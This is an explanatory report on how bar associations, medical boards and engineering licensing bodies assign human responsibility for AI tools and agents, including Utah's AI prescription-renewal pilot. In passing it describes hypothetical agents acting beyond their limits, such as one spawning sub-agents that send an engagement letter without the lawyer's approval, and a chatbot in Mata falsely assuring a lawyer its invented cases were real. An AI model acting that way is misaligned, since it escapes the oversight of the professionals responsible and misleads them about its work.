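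The rule also defines when a lawyer is responsible for a nonlawyer's conduct that would have broken the rules if a lawyer had done it. Under the ABA's model, a lawyer is responsible if they ordered the conduct or ratified it knowing what it was. A manager or direct supervisor is also responsible if they learned of the conduct in time to avoid or reduce its consequences and failed to act. *Watching Over, Watching Out* (2012), an article in the *Kansas Law Review*, explains that the rule therefore does not impose vicarious liability. A lawyer whose paralegal does something terrible despite proper training and supervision has not broken the rule.

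In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance". In *Who supervises the system?* (2026), Meyers and Adler, the chief executive and the AI governance director of the large American law firm Akerman, see this as partly anticipating systems that do legal work, since the rule's comments now covered technology-enabled services. Examples in the comments include a company that manages documents for a lawsuit and an online service that stores client files. A lawyer using such a service should consider the provider's experience and reputation and the arrangements for protecting client information.

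The new title made less difference than it might seem to, because the revisions on outsourcing changed the comments but not the text of the rules, according to the ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing*. The text still covers nonlawyers whom a lawyer employs, retains or associates with, and it refers to "the person's conduct". This describes a software company better than it describes the company's software. Florida's *Rule 4-5.3* still uses the old title, which refers to "Nonlawyer Assistants".

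### Assistant, vendor or the lawyer's own competence

Suppose the discovery agent takes an out-of-date address from the file and sends the draft to the client's former business partner, who is now suing the client. State bars have three theories of what the lawyer should have supervised, and a disciplinary case would depend on different facts under each.

Alabama's bar considers AI "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant". On that view, a lawyer must make reasonable efforts to supervise the agent, such as limiting what it can send and checking what it has sent. A partner who never worked on the matter could be at fault because the firm had no such measures. A lawyer with good procedures would have a defence even if the agent sent a draft to an opponent. The theory's weakness is that it relies on an analogy. Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing* describes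 the Alabama document as a formal opinion, which gives the analogy some weight, but a lawyer facing a charge could still argue that a rule about a "person" does not cover software.

Oregon avoids that argument by starting with the vendor. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) covers systems that talk to prospective clients on a lawyer's website, some of which use agents. Under rule 5.3, the bar expects lawyers to ensure that the company supplying the chatbot performs competently and protects confidential information. That may involve checking the company's references, credentials, security policies and hiring practices, and putting specific confidentiality terms in the contract. Because one company's product often runs on another's software, the lawyer should look into those other companies too.

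This works well if client information leaks from the vendor's servers, but badly for the misdirected draft, where the vendor may have done nothing wrong. The product sent the email to the address in the firm's file, as the firm had set it up to do.

Most of the opinion is about supervising the provider, as NWSidebar says, but the Oregon State Bar also relies on rule 5.3 when it calls it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for an agent's independent actions. In the bar's example, an agent with the goal of turning an enquirer into a client might create one agent to collect information and another to draft an engagement letter, and one of these new agents might send the letter without consulting the lawyer. The recipient could then reasonably believe that the lawyer had taken the case, and in Oregon whether somebody is a client depends on that reasonable belief. Checking the provider's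 references would not prevent this, so lawyers need the advice about approval as well as the advice about supervising the provider.

In California, supervising the agent is part of the lawyer's own competence. A footnote in the practical guidance states that "the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents", and distinguishes this ordinary sense of supervision from the specific duties in rules 5.1 to 5.3. The duty therefore applies whether or not software can be an assistant. A sole practitioner with no staff has the same duty as a partner, and choosing a reputable vendor does not satisfy it.

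California has the most detailed account of what a lawyer must understand about an agent, but its competence rule is one of the hardest to enforce. Rule 1.1(a) sets a high threshold for discipline, so one careless email setting probably would not violate it.

A regulator can use more than one theory. Sending a client's draft to an opponent raises a confidentiality problem under any of them, and Alabama's bar cites both the competence rule and the supervision rules in its section on agents. The theories differ more in who can be charged. Under rule 5.3, a regulator can charge the partner whose firm had no procedures, even if an associate set up the agent, whereas an incompetence charge is against the lawyer who used the agent. In California, managers must still set clear AI policies and train the lawyers and staff who use the tools.

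### What the lawyer has to understand

Under California's guidance, a lawyer must understand an agent's common failure modes as well as its autonomy, triggers, data access and safeguards. For the discovery agent, the lawyer must know that it can send the email as well as write it, and that a new file is enough to start it without a prompt.

Data access is probably where most firms would go wrong, because the easiest way to install an agent is to connect it to the whole document system. The State Bar of California warns that a poorly configured agent may disclose one client's information in another client's matter, and it expects lawyers to know what the agent can access and to limit that access. Lawyers can't rely on a vendor's general marketing assurances, and may need to consult an IT or security specialist.

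An agent's failure modes are harder to learn about because lawyers rarely know how often it makes mistakes on their own work, as is also true of research tools. Alabama's bar recommends looking at a tool's published accuracy rates before using it, but a product's accuracy in legal research is weak evidence of how reliably it counts days.

What the lawyer learns will also go out of date. California's guidance counts periodic reassessment as part of competence, because updates can change what a system does, but it doesn't say how often. It also calls for reassessment when the lawyer gives the system a new kind of legal task. A vendor may replace the underlying model without the lawyer noticing, so a careful firm would want its contract to require notice of such changes. The firm could also keep twenty closed files with known deadlines and run them through the agent after every update, which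 would expose a badly broken date calculation before it affected a live case.

Comparing an agent to a human assistant can mislead lawyers. A lawyer has reason to check a paralegal less after five years of good work, but an agent's five-year record may be evidence about a product that has since changed. Alabama's bar also compares an AI draft to one by a first-year associate, which is useful advice about how closely to read it. But an associate who can't remember where a fact came from will usually admit it, whereas the lawyer in *Mata* relied on a chatbot's false assurances that the cases it had made up were real.

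California's bar adds that a competent lawyer must keep control of strategy as well as catch fabrications. It points out that agents may choose the order of the legal steps and decide which issues come first. Suppose that in the discovery draft, the agent has answered question 12 fully and accurately. The lawyer finds no error and moves on without considering whether to object to the question, and so loses a good objection.

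### Written limits, checkpoints and logs

Alabama's bar advises firms to define in writing which tasks an agent may and may not perform autonomously. For the discovery agent, this could be half a page that allows it to read the current client's file, draft responses and propose deadlines, but not to send anything to anyone. A written limit only helps if the software's permissions match it, because the policy guides the firm's staff but does not stop the agent. The National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) likewise argues that lawyers must control what an agent may do as well as check what it wrote.

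The bar also reproduces ten "commandments" for legal agents, written by Steven Cordero and published by Akerman. They include accepting prompts only from the attorney, never impersonating a human and never hallucinating. The discovery agent would break the rule about prompts as soon as it started, because it is triggered by a new file, not by the attorney. No developer can yet promise that an agent will never hallucinate. Cordero concedes that built-in values will not ensure compliance on their own, and Alabama's bar agrees. Removing the agent's permission to send email is a more dependable control, because it works even when the agent goes wrong.

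The bar's strictest advice, to require a documented human checkpoint before any action, may slow a firm down less than it seems. If drafting does not count as an action, the agent can draft overnight and leave the email, the deadline and the case update for approval, so the firm keeps most of the time saved. Because the advice asks for a "human" checkpoint, a trained paralegal could approve a calendar entry, though other parts of the guide require a lawyer for work product and messages to clients. Oregon similarly lets trained staff review a chatbot's conversations for signs that it has created an attorney-client relationship.

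Regular audits of the agent's activity logs are the last of these controls. An audit would uncover the misdirected draft, but if the firm audits weekly, the opponent may have had it for six days. Logs are also better evidence of what an agent did than of what it missed. Alabama's bar warns that the other side in a lawsuit may sometimes be able to obtain them. A firm that deleted its logs quickly to prevent this would have little to show a regulator who asked how it had supervised the agent.

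### New York and Florida

The guidelines that the New York State Bar Association approved on 31 October 2026 cover agents under the duties of supervision. Guideline 9D, "Supervision of Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems", puts Alabama's assistant and Oregon's vendor under one heading. Guideline 9E, "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act", deals separately with the authority to act. A separate guideline, 1A, covers competent use of AI tools.

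Katz (2026) writes in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* that one aim of the guidelines is to "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands". Choosing an objection is clearly a legal decision. Counting 30 days from a date is usually arithmetic, but it becomes a legal decision if the parties dispute the date of service, and an agent may not flag when that happens.

Florida's proposed opinion, which has not yet had a first vote, would instead bar agents from taking depositions (questioning witnesses under oath before trial), negotiating claims or doing anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment.

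A ban on named tasks is easy to follow, because nobody has to decide how much review a deposition taken by an agent would need. A ban on the general category of tasks that call for judgment is much less clear. Deciding which discovery questions to object to takes judgment, so on a literal reading the agent could not draft the response. The ban seems more likely to allow the agent to suggest objections as long as the lawyer decides which to make. Alabama's bar similarly tells lawyers never to delegate legal judgment, negotiation or strategy to AI.

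Like New York's guidelines, the Florida opinion would be advisory, so a lawyer who let an agent negotiate a settlement would face a charge under the ordinary rules.

### Who is the supervising lawyer overnight?

A discovery agent running overnight may be working for a partner who bought the system, an associate who configured it and another lawyer whose name is on the file. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI products to lawyers, warns of "accountability diffusion", meaning that after a chain of autonomous decisions it is hard to tell where human judgment ended.

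Rule 5.3 does not require the supervisor to be present. A lawyer who has gone home still supervises a paralegal who is working late, and the same reasoning makes the lawyer in charge of the matter the natural supervisor of the agent. But the rule refers to direct supervisory authority, and that lawyer may have no power to change the agent's settings. If only the associate or the IT department can change them, the firm has made one person responsible for an agent that others control, and the managers who arranged this are at least partly at fault.

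Worse, the agent in Alabama's example could work overnight on a matter that has no supervising lawyer, if a receptionist opens the file at six in the evening and the firm does not assign it to a lawyer until the next day. The firm can prevent this by having the agent start only when the file names a lawyer who has accepted the work.

The Solicitors Journal article proposes that legal duties should follow from the decision to let an agent act without a human reviewing the action first. The person who gave permission would then be responsible, even if they were asleep when the agent acted. Rule 5.3 already allows something close to this. A lawyer who sets an agent to email drafts to clients automatically has arguably ordered it to send unreviewed drafts. But the lawyer has not ordered it to send a draft to an opponent, so the regulator would have to show that the lawyer failed to make reasonable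 efforts to prevent that error.

A supervisor also becomes responsible after learning of the conduct while there is still time to limit the damage. Once the lawyer reads the log in the morning and learns of the misdirected email, they must act, for instance by asking the recipient to delete it and telling the client. A lawyer who never opens the log may never learn of the email, but is still at risk because ignoring the log suggests a lack of reasonable efforts.

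Under California's guidance, a subordinate lawyer, such as an associate, who is told to use an agent must still exercise independent judgment about whether that use is consistent with their own duties.

### Must a lawyer approve everything?

Meyers and Adler argue that lawyers now have to supervise "a system of delegated decisions" and not just an answer. This fits the discovery agent, whose draft is only one of several things that can go wrong. Their description also suggests system-level oversight, in which a lawyer supervises an agent through its permissions, tests, logs and stopping points instead of reading every output. That doesn't appear to be enough under California's guidance, which makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings".

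For the draft and the email, system-level oversight falls short of the California guidance. Under that guidance, a lawyer must review anything that goes to a court and must not let an agent file documents by itself. Client information needs both safeguards and human review before it leaves the firm, and good permissions and logs would satisfy only the safeguards requirement.

Entries in the calendar and the case system are a more doubtful case. A firm might test the agent's date calculations on old files, check a sample of new entries every week and let the rest through. If each calendar entry counts as an output or a decision, the firm has not approved all of the agent's outputs and decisions. "Responsible for reviewing" could mean only that the lawyer answers for the adequacy of the review, but the word "all" makes that reading strained. Alabama's checkpoint before any action would not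 allow unapproved entries either.

In this example, approving everything is at least feasible. An agent that handles forty new files a month would produce a draft, an email, a deadline and a set of changes to the case system for each. Only the drafts take long to review, and a lawyer would have to read those anyway. Alabama and California also let lawyers who bill by the hour charge for the review time. Stephens objects that checking every step means redoing the work. That objection is stronger if "decisions", which California's guidance does not define, includes every search the agent ran and every document it passed over.

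A California lawyer who relied on testing and sampling for calendar entries would therefore depart from the guidance, but would not necessarily break any rule. The June draft of the competence comment doesn't expressly require lawyers to verify deadlines. It does require professional judgment, which could include deciding, based on good tests, that nobody needs to approve each date. If the state Supreme Court adopts the comment as drafted, the official comment may permit what the State Bar's own guidance seems to forbid.

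## Physicians: clinical responsibility and tools that act without a doctor

Utah has agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions. Under the agreement, physicians will eventually check only a sample of the renewals, after they have gone out. To allow this, the state had to waive rules that make a licensed person responsible for every prescription.

In most states, a medical board enforces those rules. To get a licence, a doctor must earn a medical degree, pass a national examination and complete a period of supervised hospital training. After that, the board mostly acts on complaints and reports. If a case concerns treatment, other physicians usually advise on whether it met the standard of care. The board can reprimand a physician, restrict what they may do, or suspend or revoke their licence.

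The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards, has none of these powers. It co-owns the licensing examination that most American doctors take and writes policies that a board may adopt or ignore. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary, notes that the FSMB's 2024 report on AI is nonbinding, but that members of nine medical boards sat on the committee responsible for it. The report is therefore a fair guide to how boards may apply their own rules.

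### What the FSMB expects of a physician

The FSMB's 2024 policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, begins by stating that the boards have authority over physicians but not over tools. A physician who uses AI is ultimately responsible for that use and should be accountable for any harm. Boards should apply more scrutiny as a tool's functions come closer to the practice of medicine.

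If a tool recommends a blood thinner for a patient with an irregular heartbeat, a physician who follows the recommendation should be prepared to explain why, for example by citing the patient's risk of stroke. A physician who can't give a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who rejects the recommendation, perhaps because the patient keeps falling, should document the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient comes to harm.

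The record should show how the physician used the tool's output whether they agreed with it or not, but the policy expressly requires a written rationale only for disagreement. This gives a busy doctor a small extra reason to agree.

The FSMB does not want boards to ban tools whose reasoning is too complex for people to follow. It expects the physician to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its output, and to explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. The physician can use medical knowledge to explain the decision, but the interpretation of how the tool reached its output may be little more than a guess.

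The policy says physicians "should regularly engage" in accredited continuing education on the uses, benefits and risks of AI. It does not specify a number of hours or require a test.

### When the hospital chose the tool

The FSMB also expects physicians to know about a tool's design, training data and outputs, so that they can judge its reliability and spot bias. This is reasonable for a doctor who buys software for their own practice. But a hospital physician may suddenly find a new alert in the records system, and may have no say in the purchase or access to the vendor's data.

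A hospital can test how well such an alert performs, but even a diligent physician can't do so during a shift. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis alert that hundreds of American hospitals had received from their records vendor. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and was considerably less accurate than the vendor had reported. The researchers needed the records of more than 27,000 patients to find this out.

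The FSMB recommends that hospitals and insurers that select tools give physicians training and performance reports, and regularly review how well the tools work. But medical boards license physicians, not hospitals, so if a hospital supplies no performance report, the board can discipline only the physician who used the tool without one.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American physicians, would shift more of the responsibility away from physicians. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution submitted to one of the AMA's sections, reprints the AMA's existing policy. Under that policy, developers should disclose a tool's limitations, the data used to train it and the evidence that it works. Whoever mandates a tool should be liable if the mandate prevents others from reducing the risk, and physicians should not be liable for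 a tool's performance if they had no reason to know of concerns about it. The AMA is protecting its members here, but its rule puts liability on the people who have the information. The FSMB's policy makes a physician responsible once he or she "chooses to use AI", which hardly describes a physician who receives an alert that the hospital switched on.

### How Utah's system renews a prescription

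Suppose a man in rural Utah is about to run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and can't see a doctor for six weeks. The signed contract for the state's pilot, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out the process. He opens an account with Doctronic, an AI company, acknowledges a notice that he is dealing with AI, and proves his identity through an outside service. He then photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks that the name on the label is his. It also searches Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions, and refers the case to a Utah-licensed clinician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose.

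Otherwise the software takes a medical history. It asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working, what side effects he has noticed, what else he takes and whether he has any allergies. It also asks about recent changes in his health and whether he has had the appropriate laboratory tests. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either refers him to a physician or sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to his pharmacy.

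The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The software may renew only the roughly 190 drugs on an agreed list. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

A physician sees every case that the software refers. For the renewals it approves, review changes in three phases.

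| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What a reviewer who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Stop it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Contact the patient or pharmacy |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10 percent of renewals, monthly | Follow up the sampled case and have the system corrected |

In phase two, the man may have been taking the tablets for days before a physician disagrees. In phase three, most renewals would never reach a physician unless someone asked for one, so supervision would shift from individual prescriptions to the system.

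The first two phases are meant to show that this is safe, but they are small. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, because the 95 percent upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases. If they found none in 1,250 renewals, the rate could still be as high as 0.24 percent, or about one in 400. Both figures assume that the reviewers noticed every serious error.

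The contract also changes who is answerable. Utah's licensing division agrees not to discipline a Doctronic clinician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A physician who reviews a renewal in phase one does more than that, so the waiver probably doesn't cover careless review. In phase three it would cover a physician whose name is on a renewal they never saw. Disciplining that physician for missing an error would be unfair, but under the FSMB's model no other licensed person answers to the board instead. The state can cancel the agreement, and patients keep their right to sue.

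Until the state intervened, Doctronic's terms of service discouraged patients from suing by stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called for removing the malpractice clause and said the cap should not apply to renewals. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says the courts have not settled whether the company would be responsible in the way a signing doctor is.

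### The licensing board's objection

The pilot went live in January 2026. On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for its immediate suspension in a letter listing 11 members. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It also argued that every refill requires clinical judgment, because a physician has to check for side effects and new interactions, adjust the dose and decide whether the drug is still working. Without these checks, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

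The state refused the next day. Utah's board only advises the licensing division, so it could not stop the pilot itself. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the division and the AI office said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also said the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician approved every renewal in phase one. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle made a similar argument in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), citing the review of every prescription in phase one and physicians' continued involvement afterwards.

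The review in phase one is a good reason not to suspend that phase, but it doesn't resolve the board's objection to the later phases, which were the purpose of the pilot. If a physician must reassess every refill, reviewing a 5 percent sample doesn't meet the standard, however well the software performs.

### The case for access

The AI office's best reply is that ordinary renewals don't meet the board's standard either. Its memorandum describes clinicians who approve refill requests from a queue, often for colleagues' patients, after limited review of recent test results. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they can't see. A Utah pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. Mello adds in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that patients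 who email for a renewal are asking overworked prescribers for unpaid work, and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time.

The memorandum cites an estimate that 22 percent of Utah adults lack a primary care provider. Without the software, these patients may have a gap in treatment, and missing a month of blood pressure tablets is also risky. A competence standard that counts only the software's errors would ignore that harm.

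The size of the benefit is much less certain. The office and Doctronic both cite an estimate that 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to patients not taking their medication, but people stop taking drugs for many reasons. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the medicine. Renewing a prescription with software does not help those patients pay for it. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit.

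The memorandum also concedes that the comparison with other settings is incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. A long medical history matters most in chronic disease, which is the pilot's target. The office responds that the drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list in the contract includes metformin, statins and levothyroxine, and the memorandum names kidney, liver and thyroid tests as potentially relevant to such renewals. Choosing low-risk drugs therefore reduces the danger from missing records less than the office suggests.

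The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their health records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and record the reasons of those who declined both, but it did not make access to records compulsory. It was stricter about some drugs, and proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a physician at around day 90. For these drugs, the office effectively accepted the board's argument that renewal needs regular clinical reassessment.

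### What the first results measure

Doctronic's first five months of data appeared in May. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the rest, the reviewer asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. When the software declined to renew, physicians agreed 69 percent of the time and thought it was too cautious in the other cases.

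The 97 percent figure deserves less weight than the 91 percent figure. A second physician looked only at cases where the first had not approved the renewal, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair test would also have sent some approved renewals to a second reviewer. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals on information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a new diagnosis, both reviewers could approve the same mistake.

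The rate at which physicians agree with the software doesn't measure how often they catch its errors, because a physician who approved everything without reading it would agree 100 percent of the time. To tell a good system from an inattentive reviewer, the state would need to place known errors among the renewals and count how many the physicians found. Yesil (2026) makes the related point in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that agreement on past cases doesn't prove that automated refills prevent harm from drugs over time. The state has started an independent review of the data.

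Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare described phase two as a check of 10 percent of cases, but the contract requires physicians to review renewals for all 1,000 patients. Reducing the review to 10 percent would remove most of the evidence phase two was supposed to provide. The AI office had also set up a joint working group with the licensing board.

Utah has meanwhile gone further. Bruce (2026) reported on 9 October, in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, that three other companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI) had pilots and that two large health systems (Intermountain and University of Utah Health) had signed on. Yesil reports that the new work includes first prescriptions for acne, which need a diagnosis, whereas a renewal can rely on one that a clinician has already made. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the licensing board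 mention about 40 more proposals.

Federal regulators seem unlikely to slow this down. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

### What medical organisations want instead

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB, 2026) announced a workgroup on 19 May to draft recommendations or model guidelines for regulating AI in medical practice. The workgroup will focus on tools that perform clinical functions with limited or no direct physician supervision, which the 2024 policy barely covered. Its tasks include identifying good practice on practitioners' qualifications, their oversight duties, and the standards of care for AI tools. The FSMB gave no date for the workgroup's report, and boards will not have to follow it.

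In a letter on 30 July, eleven organisations asked the FSMB to press the boards to oppose AI prescription renewal until regulators had reviewed its legality and safety. The organisations include unions, social workers and a physicians' group, and the letter was published by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). They want every renewal to remain attributable to a clinician who "meaningfully reviews patient-specific circumstances", which would rule out phase three.

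The letter also asks boards to require records showing when clinicians override or reject AI outputs, so that oversight is "substantive, not symbolic". Such records would help an investigator, but a physician with no overrides might be inattentive or might have received only sound recommendations. Determining which would also require planted errors or an independent second review.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote to Utah's board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The AMA's June 2026 policy is that AI should be used at the treating physician's direction. In Utah's pilot, the patient starts the process, and the doctor who first prescribed the drug does not direct it. Tyroch's resolution went further and sought model legislation against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing.

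Existing AMA policy comes closer to a competence standard. It calls for a "qualified human" at set points in clinical decisions that AI influences, meaning a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. But this requirement covers only medical skill, and trials in which physicians received wrong AI advice suggest that medical skill doesn't reliably protect them against it. Doctors' unaided skill may also fade as they use AI, so a qualification earned years ago may not be enough.

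### How doctors learn about AI, and who tests them

Medical educators have a fairly good idea of what to teach. A Vanderbilt University team led by Regina Russell interviewed 15 experts and published six areas of competence in 2023. They include basic knowledge of AI, its ethical implications, evaluating the evidence for a tool and using it with patients. Another is analysing how a tool changes the work around it, which matters when a physician becomes the last check on a queue of renewals. These are recommendations for teaching, and a medical school can follow them without any licensing body testing whether a graduate can find an AI error.

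The national licensing examination tests candidates without AI help, so it provides some evidence that a new doctor meets the AMA's definition of a qualified human. Specialty certification, which is voluntary though many hospitals require it, provides similar evidence for a particular field. Physicians have been able to become certified in clinical informatics since 2013, but that certification is mainly for people who run hospital information systems, not for every doctor who acts on an alert.

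Practising doctors can take continuing education on AI, including a 16-credit American Medical Association (AMA) course described in the AMA's *Do these 5 things to ensure AI is used ethically, safely*. An American College of Physicians position paper made competence one of three ethical guideposts for AI, according to ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026). Neither is a condition of keeping a licence. Lawmakers can, however, require training on a particular subject. Since 2023, federal law has required most clinicians who register to prescribe controlled drugs to complete eight hours on substance use disorders. A similar rule for physicians who review AI prescriptions would be easy to write, but attendance would not show that they could catch a bad renewal.

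In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council (GMC) sets professional standards and can bring cases against doctors who seriously depart from them. Its prescribing guidance makes doctors responsible for any prescription they sign, including repeats of a medicine that a colleague started. They must make sure each repeat is safe and appropriate. A doctor who let an AI issue renewals in their name without seeing them, as Utah's contract allows, would have great difficulty meeting that duty. The World Medical Association, which does not regulate doctors, also leaves ultimate clinical responsibility with the physician in its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*.

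British doctors must also renew their licence to practise, normally every five years, through regular appraisals that cover all their work. A doctor who spent a day a week approving AI renewals would have to include that work. If the employer had planted errors in the renewals, the appraisal would be a natural place to report how many the doctor had caught.

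## Engineers: responsible charge and the seal

American licensing law expects engineers to control the work while it is being done. An engineer who signed a building design that an agent finished overnight might therefore break the rules, even if the engineer reviewed it properly and the design was sound. A lawyer, by contrast, may sign a draft produced the same way after reviewing it properly.

The engineer certifies this with a seal, a stamp or digital mark bearing the engineer's name and licence number. Most American engineers never use one, because states generally exempt people who work on their employer's own products. But building departments usually won't accept structural plans without a seal. Oklahoma Administrative Rules' *Use of seal* is a typical rule. It requires engineers to seal final drawings, reports and calculations when presenting them to a client or public agency, to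 certify that they did the work themselves or had responsible charge of it. A drawing clearly marked as preliminary can go out unsealed.

The definition of responsible charge comes from a model law written by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the 69 state and territorial licensing boards. A case published by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) quotes the definition as "direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". States can adopt or alter the model law. NCEES also publishes model rules, which require a digital signature to be "under the sole control of the individual using it" (*Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting*, 2026). An engineer who gave an agent the credentials to sign and issue drawings overnight would not meet that requirement.

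### Proving control in North Carolina

In North Carolina, an engineer may seal a document only if they have been in responsible charge of the work. The engineer must have authority to change, reject or approve it "throughout the development of the work", and must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, which licenses the state's engineers, applied this to AI in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. Engineers must oversee all data entered into an AI system, use only data that a licensee has verified, and be able to reproduce the output without an AI program. They must also keep calculations, drawings, inputs and outputs to show responsible charge.

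In practice, this puts the burden of proof on the engineer. Suppose an investigator asks why a beam in a school roof is a particular size. An engineer who can answer only that the agent chose it and that it looked reasonable has not shown responsible charge, even if the beam is strong enough.

An agent's log would supply part of the record, since it can list every step and input. But the engineer also needs evidence of their own work, such as load criteria written before the agent started or a note rejecting one of its layouts. A log of 400 steps with no sign of the engineer until the last one would suggest to an investigator that the engineer did not direct the work.

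The engineer must be able to reproduce the output, but can use conventional software to do so and need not repeat every calculation. The duty to verify data is harder to meet with an agent, because an agent that looks up its own soil data or wind speeds may use figures no licensee has seen.

### Software, staff and finished designs

Engineers have long sealed work that software helped to produce. *Seven Questions on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the engineering firm SGH and the law firm Donovan Hatem, points out that sizing beams with analysis software still counts as engineering. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors likewise treats AI software as a tool, and its rules do not directly ban it.

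NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes advisory opinions on ethics cases, accepted in 1990 that engineers could seal drawings made with computer-aided design if they understood the system and its limits. In 1998 it considered the case of an engineer who had no experience designing facilities but had bought a CD-ROM that promised to make such work easy. The Board found it unethical to offer facility design services without the underlying expertise.

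These precedents cover competence better than control. A conventional program applies the method an engineer selected to the figures the engineer entered. An agent might choose the method, look up the loads, decide that the beams are too heavy and rearrange the columns before anyone has seen the first layout.

The rules on sealing other people's work are a closer match. NSPE describes a 1986 case in which a chief engineer sealed plans his staff had prepared under his general direction. He had too many projects to review every design in detail, but trusted the people he had hired. The Board found that this trust was not enough and, according to NSPE's *BER Case 20-02*, thought he should be involved in establishing the design concept.

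By that standard, an agent is not automatically disqualified for choosing its own steps, since a junior engineer chooses many steps too. The engineer could settle the concept and the loads, then let the agent work out the details. But a junior might take three weeks to design a floor, which leaves time for questions, whereas an agent might finish in ten minutes. The engineer would then have no work in progress to supervise unless they made the agent stop for approval, for instance after working out the loads and again after proposing a layout. The agent would also have to stop before changing anything the engineer had already approved.

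An engineer who receives a finished design has a weaker claim to responsible charge. In another case described by NSPE, an engineer sealed a manufacturer's drawings of an alarm system along with an interface he had designed. The Board concluded that he lacked responsible charge of the manufacturer's work because he had no part in the initial design and no control over changes to it.

NCEES's model rules let a successor take over when the original engineer is unavailable, but the successor must redo the professional work, including the calculations and code research, and may keep only the drafting. If a board applied the same rule to an agent's finished design, the engineer could lawfully seal it but would save little time.

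A disclaimer would not solve the problem either. NCEES (2025) accepts that an engineer may have to seal record drawings, which show what builders are believed to have built, and add a caveat that nobody can guarantee their accuracy. But NCEES does not consider these drawings engineering work, so the exception does not justify a caveat on a new design.

Architects have a similar concept called responsible control. The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB) defines it as control over and detailed knowledge of drawings during their preparation, and many states add that reviewing and correcting them afterwards is not enough. Martins (2024), in *Architecture board weighs in on AI use in the profession*, reports that NCARB adopted a statement on AI after 150 licensing board members attended a workshop that June. The statement, as published in Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s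 Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*, acknowledges "legitimate questions" about how AI might alter the architect's responsibility. The older definition already settles one of them, because an architect who first saw an agent's drawings when they were complete would not have had responsible control.

### The groundwater case

NSPE's Board has also considered a case about AI. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the infrastructure at the client's site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's work had retired. Engineer A drafted the report with an unfamiliar AI program that was new to the market, then checked the draft thoroughly against professional sources. Engineer A also used AI-assisted drafting tools to produce the design documents, but gave those documents only a cursory review.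 The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features, some of which local regulations required.

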